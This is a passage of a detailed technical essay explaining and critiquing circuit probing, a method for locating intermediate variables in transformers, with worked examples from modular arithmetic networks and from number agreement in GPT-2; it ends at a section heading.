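The loss that groups the vectors is the soft nearest neighbour loss, which Salakhutdinov and Hinton introduced in 2007 and Frosst and colleagues extended. For a batch of *b* vectors *x*₁, …, *x*_b with labels *y*₁, …, *y*_b, they define it as

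−(1/*b*) Σᵢ log [ Σ_{*j* ≠ *i*, *yⱼ* = *yᵢ*} exp(−‖*xᵢ* − *xⱼ*‖²/*T*) / Σ_{*k* ≠ *i*} exp(−‖*xᵢ* − *xₖ*‖²/*T*) ]

Suppose we pick a neighbour for vector *i* at random from the other vectors, with nearer vectors much more likely to be picked. The fraction is the probability that this neighbour has the same label as *i*. If this probability is close to 1 for every vector, its logarithm and the loss are both close to 0. The temperature *T* sets how much more likely near vectors are to be picked than far ones.

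Circuit probing replaces the squared distance with the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 2 for opposite ones. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is twice the cosine distance, so the change amounts to ignoring length. A circuit that writes a weak signal in the right direction therefore scores as well as one that writes a strong signal, although the weak signal may not affect the rest of the model.

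As an example, suppose the last matrix of a block has two columns. One column writes the subject's number to the first coordinate of the output, as +1 for singular and −1 for plural. The other writes the noun's identity to the second coordinate, as +2 for "author" and −2 for "farmer". The output is then (1, 2) for "author", (1, −2) for "farmer", (−1, 2) for "authors" and (−1, −2) for "farmers".

With both columns on, the cosine between "author" and "farmer", which share a label, is (1 − 4)/5 = −0.6, so their distance is 1.6. "Author" is closer to "authors", which has a different label, at a distance of 0.4. Its distance to "farmers", which also has a different label, is 2. At *T* = 1, the probability of picking "farmer" for "author" is e^−1.6 / (e^−1.6 + e^−0.4 + e^−2), or 0.20. The other three words give the same probability, so the loss is −log 0.20 = 1.61. The table shows what happens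 as the mask turns off the column for the noun.

| Mask value on the noun column | Distance to same number, other noun | Distance to same noun, other number | Probability of picking own label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.86 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.79 | 0.24 |

The loss falls steadily, so gradient descent can reach a mask that keeps only the column for number. The loss can't reach zero here, because at *T* = 1 even an opposite vector has some chance of being picked. At *T* = 0.1 the loss would fall from 12 to almost exactly 0. Frosst and colleagues use the temperature that minimizes the loss, so they don't have to choose one. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick don't state the temperature they used.

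A low loss doesn't require all the singular vectors to be alike. Frosst and colleagues note that a class can form several separate clusters and still score well, as long as each point is closer to members of its own class than to members of other classes. A block that wrote quite different vectors for singular animals and singular tools could therefore be mistaken for one that computes grammatical number.

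### A misprint in the formula

The appendix of the circuit-probing paper gives a different formula, which has no logarithm or temperature and raises e to the cosine distance instead of to minus the cosine distance. *σ²R Loss*, a 2020 paper on losses for classifiers, includes the logarithm, the temperature and the minus sign, as Frosst and colleagues do.

The missing minus sign would matter most. On the four vectors above, the printed formula gives −0.36 with both columns on and −0.06 with only the number column on. Training minimizes the loss, so it would group the vectors by noun, the opposite of the goal. The main text describes the loss as bringing outputs with the same label together, so the printed version is almost certainly a slip. "Distance" in the formula could also mean cosine similarity, in which case the sign is right and the probabilities are the ones in the table.

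Leaving out the logarithm would do less harm, because the same arrangement of vectors minimizes the loss with or without it. The logarithm gives badly placed vectors more weight in training. NeuroSurgeon's documentation calls the loss "contrastive" and refers to the paper for the definition, so it doesn't show which version the experiments used.

### From a soft mask to a hard one

Circuit probing needs mask values of 0 or 1 and, like subnetwork probing, can't train them directly. Instead of the random draws used by the hard concrete mask, it uses continuous sparsification, which has no randomness. Savarese, Silva and Maire developed this method in *Winning the Lottery with Continuous Sparsification* (2019) to make networks smaller, and they trained the weights along with the mask. For circuit probing, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick keep the weights frozen.

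Each neuron has one trainable number *s*, and its mask value is σ(β*s*), where σ is the sigmoid function. At β = 1, the mask value rises gradually with *s*. As β grows, the rise steepens around *s* = 0 until the function is nearly a step, close to 0 for negative *s* and close to 1 for positive *s*. Training raises β from 1 to 200 over 90 epochs, by about 6% per epoch.

| *s* | Mask value at β = 1 | At β = 14.1 | At β = 200 |
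|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.00005 |
| −0.01 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.99995 |

Such small values of *s* matter because *s* stays close to zero. Every *s* starts at 0, and with a learning rate of 0.001, Adam moves it by roughly 0.001 per update. If the GPT-2 masks use the same batch size of 500 as the arithmetic ones, 2,000 sentences give four updates per epoch and 360 in all, so *s* can move by about 0.36 at most. Fifty updates in the same direction are enough to determine a neuron's mask value.

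β also has to rise slowly, so that every neuron's mask value has time to change before it becomes nearly fixed. The gradient that reaches *s* is proportional to βσ(β*s*)(1 − σ(β*s*)), which is nearly zero once the mask value is close to 0 or 1. At β = 200, this expression is about 0.009 for a neuron with *s* = 0.05 and 50 for one with *s* = 0. Late in training, only neurons whose mask values are not yet close to 0 or 1 still change much.

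At the end, the mask keeps every neuron whose *s* is above zero and removes the rest. This changes little if most values are already near 0 or 1, but the 0.88 in the table becomes 1 and the 0.12 becomes 0. Savarese and colleagues insist on a strictly binary mask because fractional values would also adjust the sizes of the weights. That would defeat the purpose of a probe, whose mask should select from the block without tuning it.

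Savarese and colleagues object to random masks partly because a network's output for the same input can change drastically from one pass to the next. Their method gives the same output each time, but it has the weakness that the hard concrete distribution was built to avoid, because σ(β*s*) is never exactly 0 except through rounding. The neurons being removed therefore still contribute a little during most of training.

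The L0 penalty is λ times the sum of all the mask values, which for a binary mask is λ times the number of neurons kept. With this sum, λ has to shrink as the blocks get larger. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick use 10⁻⁶ for their small arithmetic models, 10⁻⁷ for GPT-2 Small and 10⁻⁸ for GPT-2 Medium. Cao and colleagues instead penalize the share of units kept, so their λ is comparable across models. In the summed version, each neuron kept adds very little to a loss of around 1. But every *s* starts exactly on the boundary between keeping and removing a neuron, and Adam rescales small gradients, so the penalty's small, steady gradient can remove a neuron that doesn't affect the rest of the loss. If no part of the block separates the labels, an empty mask gives the lowest total loss.

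### Testing with one stored example per value

After training, the researcher runs the masked block on the training inputs and keeps one output vector, chosen at random, for each value of the variable. For subject number, this means one singular vector and one plural vector. Each held-out input gets the label of whichever stored vector is nearest to the block's output for that input. The score is the share of held-out inputs that get the right label.

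Lepori, Serre and Pavlick call this nearest-neighbour test conservative and note that it is equivalent to a linear classifier whose weights are the stored vectors. An ordinary linear probe is trained on thousands of examples and can find a small difference among large irrelevant ones. The nearest-neighbour test has no trained weights, so it succeeds only if the mask has already made the variable the main difference between the outputs. It also guards against separate clusters, because one stored singular vector can't represent both singular animals and singular tools if they give different vectors.

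With only one stored example per label, the score depends on which examples are drawn. In the four-vector example with both columns on, suppose the stored vectors are "author" and "farmers". Then "farmer" is nearest to "farmers", "authors" is nearest to "author", and both get the wrong label. If the stored vectors are "author" and "authors", the other two get the right label. With the noun column off, every draw gives the right labels. Repeating the test with several draws would show how much of a middling score is due to luck.

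Chance on this test depends on the variable. It is 50% for subject number, which has two labels, and also about 50% for *a*² modulo 113, for a different reason. Two numbers have the same square modulo 113 only if 113 divides *a*² − *b*² = (*a* − *b*)(*a* + *b*). Since 113 is prime, it must divide one of the two factors, so for numbers from 0 to 112 either *b* = *a* or *b* = 113 − *a*. For example, 2 and 111 share the square 4, because 111² = 12,321 = 109 × 113 + 4. (The paper gives the pair as 4 and 111, but 4² is 16, and the partner of 4 is 109.) Zero has no partner, so the 113 numbers have 57 different squares.

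Now suppose the masked block only encodes which number *a* is, with an unrelated vector for each, and doesn't compute its square. The test stores 57 vectors, one for each square. If the vector for the square 4 came from an input with *a* = 2, every held-out input with *a* = 2 will match it and get the right label, because the same *a* occurs with many values of *b*. Inputs with *a* = 111 will match one of the 57 vectors more or less at random. The test therefore labels 57 of the 113 values of *a* correctly, plus about one more by chance, for an accuracy of 51%. A block that computes the square would give 2 and 111 the same vector and score near 100%.

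A linear probe has no such floor, because it is trained on examples of both 2 and 111 and can learn separately that each maps to the square 4. It can therefore reach a perfect score on a model that never squares its input. For a variable like *a* + *b*, 113 different pairs of inputs share each value. One stored example covers only one of those pairs, so a block that only identifies the inputs scores about 1%.

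### Switching the circuit off

A high score shows that some neurons in the block, acting alone, produce outputs sorted by the variable, but not that the model uses those outputs. To test whether it does, the researcher inverts the mask, which turns the circuit's neurons off and the rest of the block on, and runs the whole model. For subject number, the researcher compares the model's scores for "is" and "are". If the model uses the circuit's outputs, the wrong verb should get the higher score more often than it does with the circuit on.

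Removing any large set of neurons might damage the model, so Lepori, Serre and Pavlick also remove five random sets of the same size from outside the circuit and check that this does not cause comparable damage. This control is only possible when the circuit takes up less than half of the block, because otherwise too few other neurons remain.

The circuit probing paper uses ablation to test how the output would change if the model did not compute the variable in that block. This works only if the circuit does nothing else, which the paper considers unlikely to be completely true because single neurons often take part in several unrelated computations. It relies on the L0 penalty to keep the circuit small, and on earlier work suggesting that sparse circuits may be surprisingly specialized. Neither rules out that a neuron encoding the subject's number also encodes, say, its position, and that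 the model gets the verb wrong after ablation because it lacks the position. Ablating the random sets doesn't test for this, since they differ from the circuit in everything it does, not only in the variable.

Ablation results also support the hypothesis only if the nearest-neighbour test succeeds first. A mask trained to find a variable that the block doesn't compute may still keep some neurons, and these may matter to the model for other reasons. Removing them could then lower accuracy, which could be mistaken for evidence that the block computes the variable.

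Failing to find a circuit is weaker evidence than finding one. A model might compute a variable jointly in two blocks, with neither block's output grouped by the variable's value. It might also compute the variable twice, so that removing either copy alone changes nothing. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick say that circuit probing can't yet show that a real-world system does not perform a computation.

### Why it cannot swap one value for another

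A stricter test would change the variable instead of destroying it. If the circuit represents the subject's number, replacing "plural" with "singular" inside the model should make it switch from confidently predicting "are" to confidently predicting "is". Noise or general damage would be unlikely to do that. Causal abstraction performs this kind of swap on activations, but circuit probing can't.

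A block adds a single vector to the residual stream, and nobody knows how the circuits inside it combine to produce that vector. Their outputs don't simply add up. For example, a hidden unit in an MLP block that computes max(0, *x* + *y* − 1) outputs 1 when *x* and *y* are both 1. Turning off the column for either input makes the output 0, so the two parts sum to 0, not 1. A researcher therefore can't subtract the circuit's output for a singular subject from the block's output and add its output for a plural subject instead.

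Lepori, Serre and Pavlick leave this problem to future work. Causal abstraction requires a complete hypothesis about how a model gets from input to answer, which they consider impossible to give for tasks like predicting the next word. That seems too strong for subject number, where predicting that a swap would turn "are" into "is" depends on only one variable. Circuit probing still requires less in advance, since the researcher has to name a variable but not say how the model uses it.

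## Does circuit probing find the right variables when the answer is known?

We don't know in advance which variables GPT-2 computes, so we can't check a variable found there against a known answer. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* therefore begins with three arithmetic tasks. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick trained a small transformer from scratch on each task, with one layer, four attention heads and 128-dimensional residual vectors. Every whole number from 0 to 112 is a token with its own learned embedding, so the network isn't given the order of the numbers. It predicts the answer at a final separator token, and all the masks and probes are applied at that position.

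The known answers come from the formulas, which show what a network could use and what it doesn't need. Nobody analyzed these networks weight by weight to see what they compute, so the test is whether circuit probing agrees with the formulas and with methods that work differently.

### The rival methods

Five other methods serve as comparisons. Two of them, linear and non-linear classifier probes, decode a variable from the residual stream (the non-linear probes have a hidden layer of 256 units). The other three are meant to show whether the network uses the variable.

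In amnesic probing, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) erase from the activations the information a linear classifier could use to predict a variable, then measure how the network's behaviour changes. In *What if This Modified That?*, Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) introduced counterfactual embeddings. They train a probe, use gradient descent to alter an activation until the probe's prediction changes, and check whether the network's output changes to match.

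*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced boundless distributed alignment search (boundless DAS), a form of causal abstraction. The method learns a rotation of the activation vector and a mask that selects some of the rotated coordinates, then copies those coordinates from one input's run into another's. If a network computes *a*² − *b*², copying *a*² from a run with *a* = 3 into a run with *a* = 5 and *b* = 2 should change the answer from 21 to 5. The score is the share of swaps that give the predicted answer.

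### Squares or sums?

The network in Experiment 1 learns (*a*² − *b*²) modulo 113. It trains on 60% of the 12,769 possible pairs and gets all the others right. The experiment tests whether the network computes the two squares or the factors *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*. The table gives the results for the attention block, in percent.

| Measure | *a*² | −*b*² | *a* + *b* | *a* − *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
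| Circuit probing accuracy | 99 | 99 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear probe accuracy | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Non-linear probe accuracy | 100 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Boundless DAS, successful swaps | 98 | 99 | 1 | 1 |
| Task accuracy after ablating the circuit | 0.8 | 0.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Task accuracy after amnesic erasure | 1.8 | 1.8 | 35.3 | 35.2 |
| Counterfactual embeddings (linear probe) that give the predicted answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

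All the probes and the swaps favour the squares. Circuit probing scores 99%, whereas a block that only identified the number would score about 50%, so the masked block must give nearly the same output for *a* and 113 − *a*. The method can't establish more than that, because its loss and its nearest-neighbour test depend only on which inputs share a label. Labelling the inputs by *b*², by −*b*² or by the smaller of *b* and 113 − *b* gives the same groups and therefore the same result. This ambiguity doesn't affect the comparison here, since neither *a* + *b* nor *a* − *b* groups the inputs that way.

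The masks for *a* + *b* and *a* − *b* were empty, so there was nothing to ablate and the network still scored 100%. Ablating the circuit for either square reduced accuracy to chance, about 0.9%.

But the circuits for *a*² and −*b*² hold 53.3% and 53.5% of the block's parameters, so they share at least 6.8% of the block, and ablating one also removes part of the other. Removing half of the only attention block might ruin the network regardless of what the circuit computed. The circuits are also too large for the control with random sets of neurons. The swaps are better evidence, because they succeed only if the network gives one specific answer.

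A transfer test also supports the conclusion that the network computes squares. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick continued training the network on *a*² alone and, separately, on *a* + *b*. It learned *a*² faster than a network starting from random weights, but learned *a* + *b* more slowly. If the network had already computed *a* + *b*, it should have learned that task faster too.

Amnesic probing reduced accuracy to 35% when it erased *a* + *b*, even though no linear probe could find *a* + *b* in the activations, so there should have been nothing to erase. The erasure method, *LEACE* (2023), makes the covariance between the activations and the labels zero while changing the activations as little as possible. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that it removes at most one direction for a variable with two values. For a variable with 113 values, the limit is 112 directions out of 128. In a finite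 sample, the average activation for each value of *a* + *b* differs a little by chance, and *LEACE* may have removed directions that held only this noise. But the same erasure after the MLP block left accuracy above 99%, so the number of directions alone can't explain the drop.

Elazar and colleagues guarded against this by applying amnesic probing only where a probe could decode the variable, which would have excluded *a* + *b*. They also compared each erasure with removing the same number of random directions. In one BERT experiment, erasing the grammatical relations between words meant removing 738 of 768 directions, and word prediction accuracy fell from 94% to 7%. Removing 738 random directions reduced it to 12%, so most of the drop had little to do with grammar. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick report no random-direction control for their erasures.

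The counterfactual embeddings changed the linear probes' answers as intended every time, but almost never made the network produce the predicted answer. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick conclude that the altered activations act as adversarial examples, which change the probe's answer without representing a different input, so they don't take the result as evidence that the network ignores the squares. Tucker and colleagues had argued that their own method differed from an adversarial attack because it moved activations between two valid readings of an ambiguous sentence, such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog [MASK] falling", where either "was" or "were" can fill the gap. That argument doesn't carry over to arithmetic inputs, which have only one reading.

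This comparison may also have put Tucker and colleagues' method at a disadvantage. They altered activations with a learning rate of 0.0001, while the arithmetic experiments used 0.1. Steps that large could push an activation far from anything the network normally produces.

### Two tasks with one variable in common

Experiment 2 tests whether a network has separate circuits for separate variables. One network learns two tasks and reads a task token followed by three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*. The answers to both tasks depend on *a* modulo 29. The answer to Task 1 also depends on *b* modulo 31, and the answer to Task 2 also depends on *c* modulo 23.

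In the attention block, circuit probing and linear probes found the two variables each task needs but not the one it ignores. Boundless DAS gave the same result, with 93% or 94% of swaps succeeding. The non-linear probe also decoded the ignored variable. Counterfactual embeddings again did not help. Changing the ignored variable should not change the answer, but the network's answer stayed the same only about 2% of the time.

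Lepori, Serre and Pavlick then ablated the circuits. The table gives the percent accuracy on both tasks after each ablation and after erasing the same variable with amnesic probing.

| Variable removed | Circuit ablated: Task 1 | Circuit ablated: Task 2 | Amnesic: Task 1 | Amnesic: Task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, found on Task 1 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Shared, found on Task 2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
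| Task 1's own | 3.2 | 28.1 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| Task 2's own | 48 | 4.8 | 3.7 | 4.5 |

The rows for the shared variable match the hypothesis, but an ablation that broke the whole network would give the same results. The evidence for separate circuits is in the last two rows, where ablating one task's variable leaves the other task partly working. The separation is far from complete. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick don't give the accuracy before ablation, but the success of the swaps suggests that it was above 90%. If so, Task 2 lost about two thirds of its accuracy from ablating a variable it doesn't use. They don't report the effect of ablating random neurons here, which would show whether the remaining 28.1% accuracy is impressive.

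The ablation also covered only part of each circuit. GPT-2's attention block stores the query, key and value matrices as one tensor and the output matrix as another. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick found that the circuits for the two tasks' own variables overlapped almost completely in the output matrix and were mostly distinct in the other tensor. They then ablated only the weights in the tensor where the circuits differed. That is a reasonable way to explore a network, but they chose which weights to ablate after seeing where ablation was likely to separate the tasks. The result shows that the network reads the two variables through partly separate weights, but not that either circuit can be removed whole without harming the other task. The overlap in the output matrix suggests that removing a whole circuit would harm the other task.

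The overlap may also explain why amnesic probing found no separation. If the same output weights write both variables, the variables probably occupy many of the same directions in the residual stream, so erasing one damages the other. Ablation acts on the weights that read the inputs, before the two variables come together. In that case, amnesic probing was right about the activations but unsuited to a question about weights.

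### A variable that forms during training

Some networks first memorize their training examples and only much later, in a sudden jump, begin to answer new ones correctly, which is called grokking. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) studied this in small transformers that learn addition modulo a prime. It worked out the whole algorithm, which represents numbers by a few frequencies, and then measured how well the network did with only those frequencies and how well it did without them. It found that the mechanism for general addition builds up gradually before the jump.

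*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) observes that researchers usually derive such measures from the finished network, then apply them to earlier checkpoints. With circuit probing, they can instead train a new mask at each checkpoint without first working out the whole algorithm.

The network in Experiment 3 learns (*a*² + *b*) modulo 113 from a third of the possible (*a*, *b*) pairs. Its accuracy on unseen pairs rises slowly until epoch 10,000, then climbs to nearly 100% by epoch 17,500. Circuit probing accuracy for *a*² increases during training and passes 90% before epoch 10,000, so the circuit forms before the network generalizes. Boundless DAS also finds that *a*² matters more to the answer as training continues. Linear and non-linear probes decode *a*² almost perfectly from very early in training, when the network has only begun to memorize.

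The probes' results differ because a network can store each training answer without treating 5 and 108 alike, although both have the square 25 modulo 113. A general solution benefits from treating them alike. Circuit probing measures whether the network has started to do so, while the classifiers can learn the equivalence from their own labels. The early checkpoints also serve as a partial random-model control, since the mask couldn't produce the right grouping from a network that hadn't yet learned it. This tests what a mask learns by itself more directly than comparing bit counts does, though the mask has at most 512 on-off choices here.

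The formula doesn't involve *b*², so Lepori, Serre and Pavlick used *b*² to check for false positives. Circuit probing scored 54.9% on the trained network, just above chance (about 50%), and stayed near that value throughout training. Linear and non-linear probes scored 100%.

### Why a linear probe finds a square that nobody computed

The network has to carry *b* to the last token, because it needs *b* for the answer. Once a linear probe can tell which number *b* is, it can learn any property of that number. Suppose each of the 113 values of *b* contributes its own vector, and put these vectors in the columns of a 128 × 113 matrix **E**. There are fewer vectors than dimensions, so they can be linearly independent. Then (**E**ᵀ**E**)⁻¹**E**ᵀ turns the vector for *b* into a list of 113 numbers, with a 1 in position *b* and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying by a table **Y** of labels gives a linear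 probe

**W** = **Y**(**E**ᵀ**E**)⁻¹**E**ᵀ

which returns the right label for every *b*. The table can hold squares, the answer to whether *b* is prime, or labels drawn at random, as in Hewitt and Liang's control task.

The classifier's measured accuracy is 100%, even though the real activation also contains information about *a* and 226 vectors can't all be linearly independent in 128 dimensions. The classifier only needs to give the correct label the highest score, which is easier than producing exact ones and zeros.

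This makes the linear probe's success in Experiment 1 less informative. Suppose the attention block merely copied both numbers to the last token, so that its output was a vector for *a* plus a vector for *b*. The probe could then decode both squares, but it could not reliably decode *a* + *b*. The probe's score for each label *k* would have the form *u_k*(*a*) + *v_k*(*b*). If *a* is fixed, *a* + *b* modulo 113 takes every value once as *b* varies, and the same holds with *a* and *b* swapped. The correct label's average score over all pairs therefore equals the average score of all the labels, which is impossible if the correct label always scores highest.

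So if a block only copied its inputs, a linear probe would find the squares but not the sums, which is what the probe did. Real attention blocks don't simply add two vectors, but this result still can't distinguish a network that squares from one that copies. Circuit probing can, because it would score about 50% on the squares if the network only copied.

The same reasoning explains why amnesic probing did badly in Experiment 3. Its results implied that *a*² mattered from the start of training and that *b*² mattered throughout, though the effect of erasing *b*² was much smaller by the end. The vector for each *b* is the average of the vectors for *b* and 113 − *b*, plus a remainder that has opposite signs for the two. The average depends only on *b*². Erasing *b*² removes the average and leaves the remainder, so the network loses much of its information about *b* itself. Lepori, Serre and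 Pavlick make the more general point that erasing either square amounts to destroying the input.

Circuit probing uses the block's output, while the classifiers used the residual stream. This difference doesn't explain why the methods disagree, because classifiers trained on the block's output gave almost the same results as those trained on the residual stream.

### A failed circuit can still break the network

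Ablating the circuit for *a*² destroyed the network's performance. Ablating the circuit for *b*² did too, although the probing score had already shown that this circuit doesn't compute *b*².

Unlike the masks for *a* + *b* in Experiment 1, the mask for *b*² was not empty, probably because neurons carrying *b* lower the loss even if they don't square it. About half of the examples with the same *b*² also have the same *b*, so grouping by *b* also groups many examples with the same label. The mask keeps those neurons, and the network fails without them because it needs *b*. The L0 penalty therefore protects against false circuits only when nothing in the block helps with the labels.

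The ablation result means little unless the probe succeeded, and a probe can succeed partially. A score of 54.9% is clearly a failure here because the 50% level follows from the arithmetic. If the score were 75%, a researcher would have to decide whether the block computes the variable badly or does something else.

### The mask or the loss?

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick tested whether the loss alone explains circuit probing's success by training a linear map with the same contrastive loss and evaluating it with the same nearest-neighbour test. The map's output had 113 dimensions, which gave it as many parameters as the ordinary linear probes, about 14,500.

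The probe trained with circuit probing's loss but no mask generally scored poorly. It distinguished relevant variables from irrelevant ones in Experiments 1 and 2 but not in Experiment 3, so the loss alone is not enough. Training a mask with a classification head would show whether masking is enough without the loss, but the paper doesn't report that test.

### Decodable but not used

Other studies of arithmetic find the same gap. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained ten-layer transformers to take a number *N*, a base *B* and a digit position *D*, and output the digit at that position when *N* is written in base *B*. The answer is ⌊*N*/*B*^*D*⌋ modulo *B*, so for *N* = 255, *B* = 16 and *D* = 1, it is 15. The formula suggests computing *B*^*D*, dividing *N* by it, rounding down and taking the remainder modulo *B*.

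Linear probes found these steps. At the token that gives *D*, they predicted *B*^*D* almost perfectly (an *R*² of 1.00) and the rounded quotient nearly as well (0.96), though probes could predict some of this even before training. Darade and Thorat then replaced what the output positions read from that token with what they would have read on another input. Changing *N* or *B* in the other input never changed the answer, as it should have if the output positions were reading the quotient. Changing *D* alone produced the other input's answer in 99.84% of cases. The quotient was decodable at that token, but the output positions took only *D* from it. Darade and Thorat limit this conclusion to the one route they tested, though a wider search for a sparse circuit also found that *N*, *B* and *D* mostly reach the output separately.

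The problem persists in larger models and other tasks. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), probes succeeded in 89% of 1,620 cases of arithmetic concepts in three large language models. The paper concludes that probe accuracy alone isn't evidence of structure specific to a concept. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), probes could read how deeply brackets were nested, but removing the directions they used had almost no effect on behaviour.

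A low score can also be misleading. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, the object tokens influenced the answer, although linear probes could only weakly decode the count from them. Circuit probing's 1% on *a* + *b* is convincing mainly because the swaps and the transfer test support it.

### From toy models to language models

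The arithmetic experiments give good evidence that circuit probing resists one false positive, where a probe predicts a variable from the identity of the input. I expect this advantage to carry over to language models, because it comes from the method's low capacity and from testing with one stored example per value.

These tests give less evidence about whether the method can find a small circuit in a block that does many other things. The one-layer networks do little besides the task, and the circuits for the squares take up half the block. A block of GPT-2 handles many properties of many words at once. A small network also has few places where a variable could be. With only one attention block, it has no variables that two layers compute together, so the search can't miss one.

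The researcher also has to think of the right variable. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes earlier work in which transformers learned modular addition by one of two algorithms. The "Clock" algorithm resembles the way people read a clock face, but the "Pizza" algorithm was unfamiliar. Experiment 1 had only two candidate variables, both from school algebra. When both fail, circuit probing does not show what a third might be.

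Swaps could still provide a check in larger models, at least on narrow tasks. Wu and colleagues applied boundless DAS to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion weights, as it judged whether a price fell between two limits. The swaps supported an algorithm with two yes-or-no variables for whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper one. Swaps of these variables succeeded at least as often as Alpaca gave the right answer, which was 85% of the time. Swaps based on two other algorithms that would also solve the task succeeded only about 72% of the time.

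Boundless DAS uses a rotation, which is linear, so it avoids the problem Sutter and colleagues found with unrestricted maps. This restriction may matter little, since *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable non-linearly. Running circuit probing on the price task would test whether it finds the same two variables in a model that does much more than arithmetic.

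## What has circuit probing found in GPT-2?

After the arithmetic tasks, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick applied circuit probing to two pretrained language models, GPT-2 Small (about 124 million weights) and GPT-2 Medium (about 355 million weights in 24 layers). They looked for one variable, the grammatical number of a noun, in two constructions where getting the number wrong produces an ungrammatical word.

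### Two constructions that depend on number

An English verb has to match its subject in number, so "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" is grammatical, but with "is" it would not be. In reflexive anaphora, a reflexive pronoun has to match the noun it refers back to, so "the consultants injured themselves" is grammatical and "the consultants injured herself" is not. GPT-2 reads from left to right, so the number of the relevant noun has to be available at the last word before the verb or pronoun.

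The syntactic part of the problem is choosing the right noun when the sentence contains more than one. In "the keys to the cabinet", "cabinet" is a distractor, a noun that isn't the subject. A reflexive pronoun may refer to the first noun or the last. It refers to the surgeon after "The surgeon that the chefs love and the parents admire hated" and to the pilot after "the mechanics thought the pilot hurt".

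### The design

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick generated prefixes, or sentence beginnings, from templates that Marvin and Linzen published in 2018 to test the grammar of language models. For each construction they trained masks on 2,000 prefixes with one distractor, such as "the authors behind the assistants", and tested them on 1,000 others. Each mask used its block's output at the last token of the prefix. A second test used prefixes with two distractors, such as "the customer that the skaters like and the ministers hate". No mask had trained on prefixes like these, so a drop in performance on both tests would suggest that the same circuit handles both structures.

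They then ablated each circuit and checked which continuation GPT-2 scored higher. For verbs, GPT-2 was correct on a prefix if the right verb, "is" or "are", got the higher score. For reflexives, they compared "himself" with "themselves" and, separately, "herself" with "themselves". GPT-2 was more accurate with "himself" than with "herself", which they attribute to gender bias. They also ran the control with five random sets of neurons.

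When prefixes are scored one at a time, a model that always prefers "is" gets about half of them right. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by testing pairs such as "the key to the cabinet" and "the keys to the cabinet" and counting a pair as correct only if the model gets both right. Early in training, the paper's models always preferred the singular verb and scored below 2%.

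The subject is the first noun in all of the circuit-probing paper's agreement examples, whether they have one distractor or two. A circuit that only tracked the first noun would therefore do as well on these sentences as one that identified the subject. The reflexive examples are harder to solve this way because the referent is sometimes the last noun.

### Layer 6 of GPT-2 Small

The table shows where ablation did the most damage. Layer numbers start at 0, so layer 6 is the seventh layer. The last row comes from a separate search for where the model computes a noun's own grammatical number.

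| Variable | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Number of the subject, before the verb | Attention, layer 6 | No clear block |
| Number of the referent, before the pronoun | Attention, layer 6 | Attention, layer 7 |
| Number of the distractor, at the distractor | MLP, layer 0 | MLP, layers 1 and 0 |

In GPT-2 Small, ablating the layer 6 attention circuits substantially lowered accuracy for both constructions, with either one or two distractors. Ablating the random sets did not lower accuracy. No other block showed this pattern as strongly.

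The nearest-neighbour test doesn't single out layer 6, because the masks in most attention blocks sort their outputs correctly by grammatical number. An attention block at the last token can attend to the subject, whose vector identifies the word, so a suitable mask can probably extract the number in many layers. So in most attention blocks, circuit probing found neurons that can produce the variable, but removing them matters much less than removing the ones in layer 6.

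The scores for MLP blocks are more informative because an MLP block processes each position separately, so it can sort its outputs by the subject's number only if that information has already reached the last token. In GPT-2 Small, these scores rise after layer 6. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick infer that the information is in the residual stream after that layer but not before.

The paper's linear probes contradict the second half of this claim. They decoded number from the early layers onwards and stayed at ceiling throughout the network, in both models and for both constructions, so the information is present before layer 6. The attention block of layer 6 may make it a larger part of the vector, which would improve the results of the nearest-neighbour test.

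### Two circuits in one block

The circuits for subjects and referents share very few neurons, although they are in the same block. Three of the block's twelve attention heads (0, 3 and 7) seem to matter most for both, so the circuits use different neurons in some of the same heads. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick call the small overlap surprising, since both circuits bring a noun's number to the last token.

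The result is hard to interpret without knowing how much two circuits for the same variable would overlap. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* provides this baseline for a different method, which ranks units (individual values in the residual stream) by how much they differ between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. For each phenomenon, it selected the top 1% of units separately on two halves of the sentences, and the two selections overlapped by 63% to 95%. The average overlap was 15% to 23% between different kinds of agreement and 6% to 8% between agreement and other phenomena.

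These figures are compatible with the GPT-2 result, because two circuits that share a fifth of their neurons are still mostly distinct. But the methods count different things, and the circuit-probing paper doesn't report how much its circuits would change if the search were repeated on other sentences. If they changed a lot, the small overlap would reflect the search more than GPT-2 itself.

### What GPT-2 predicts after the ablation

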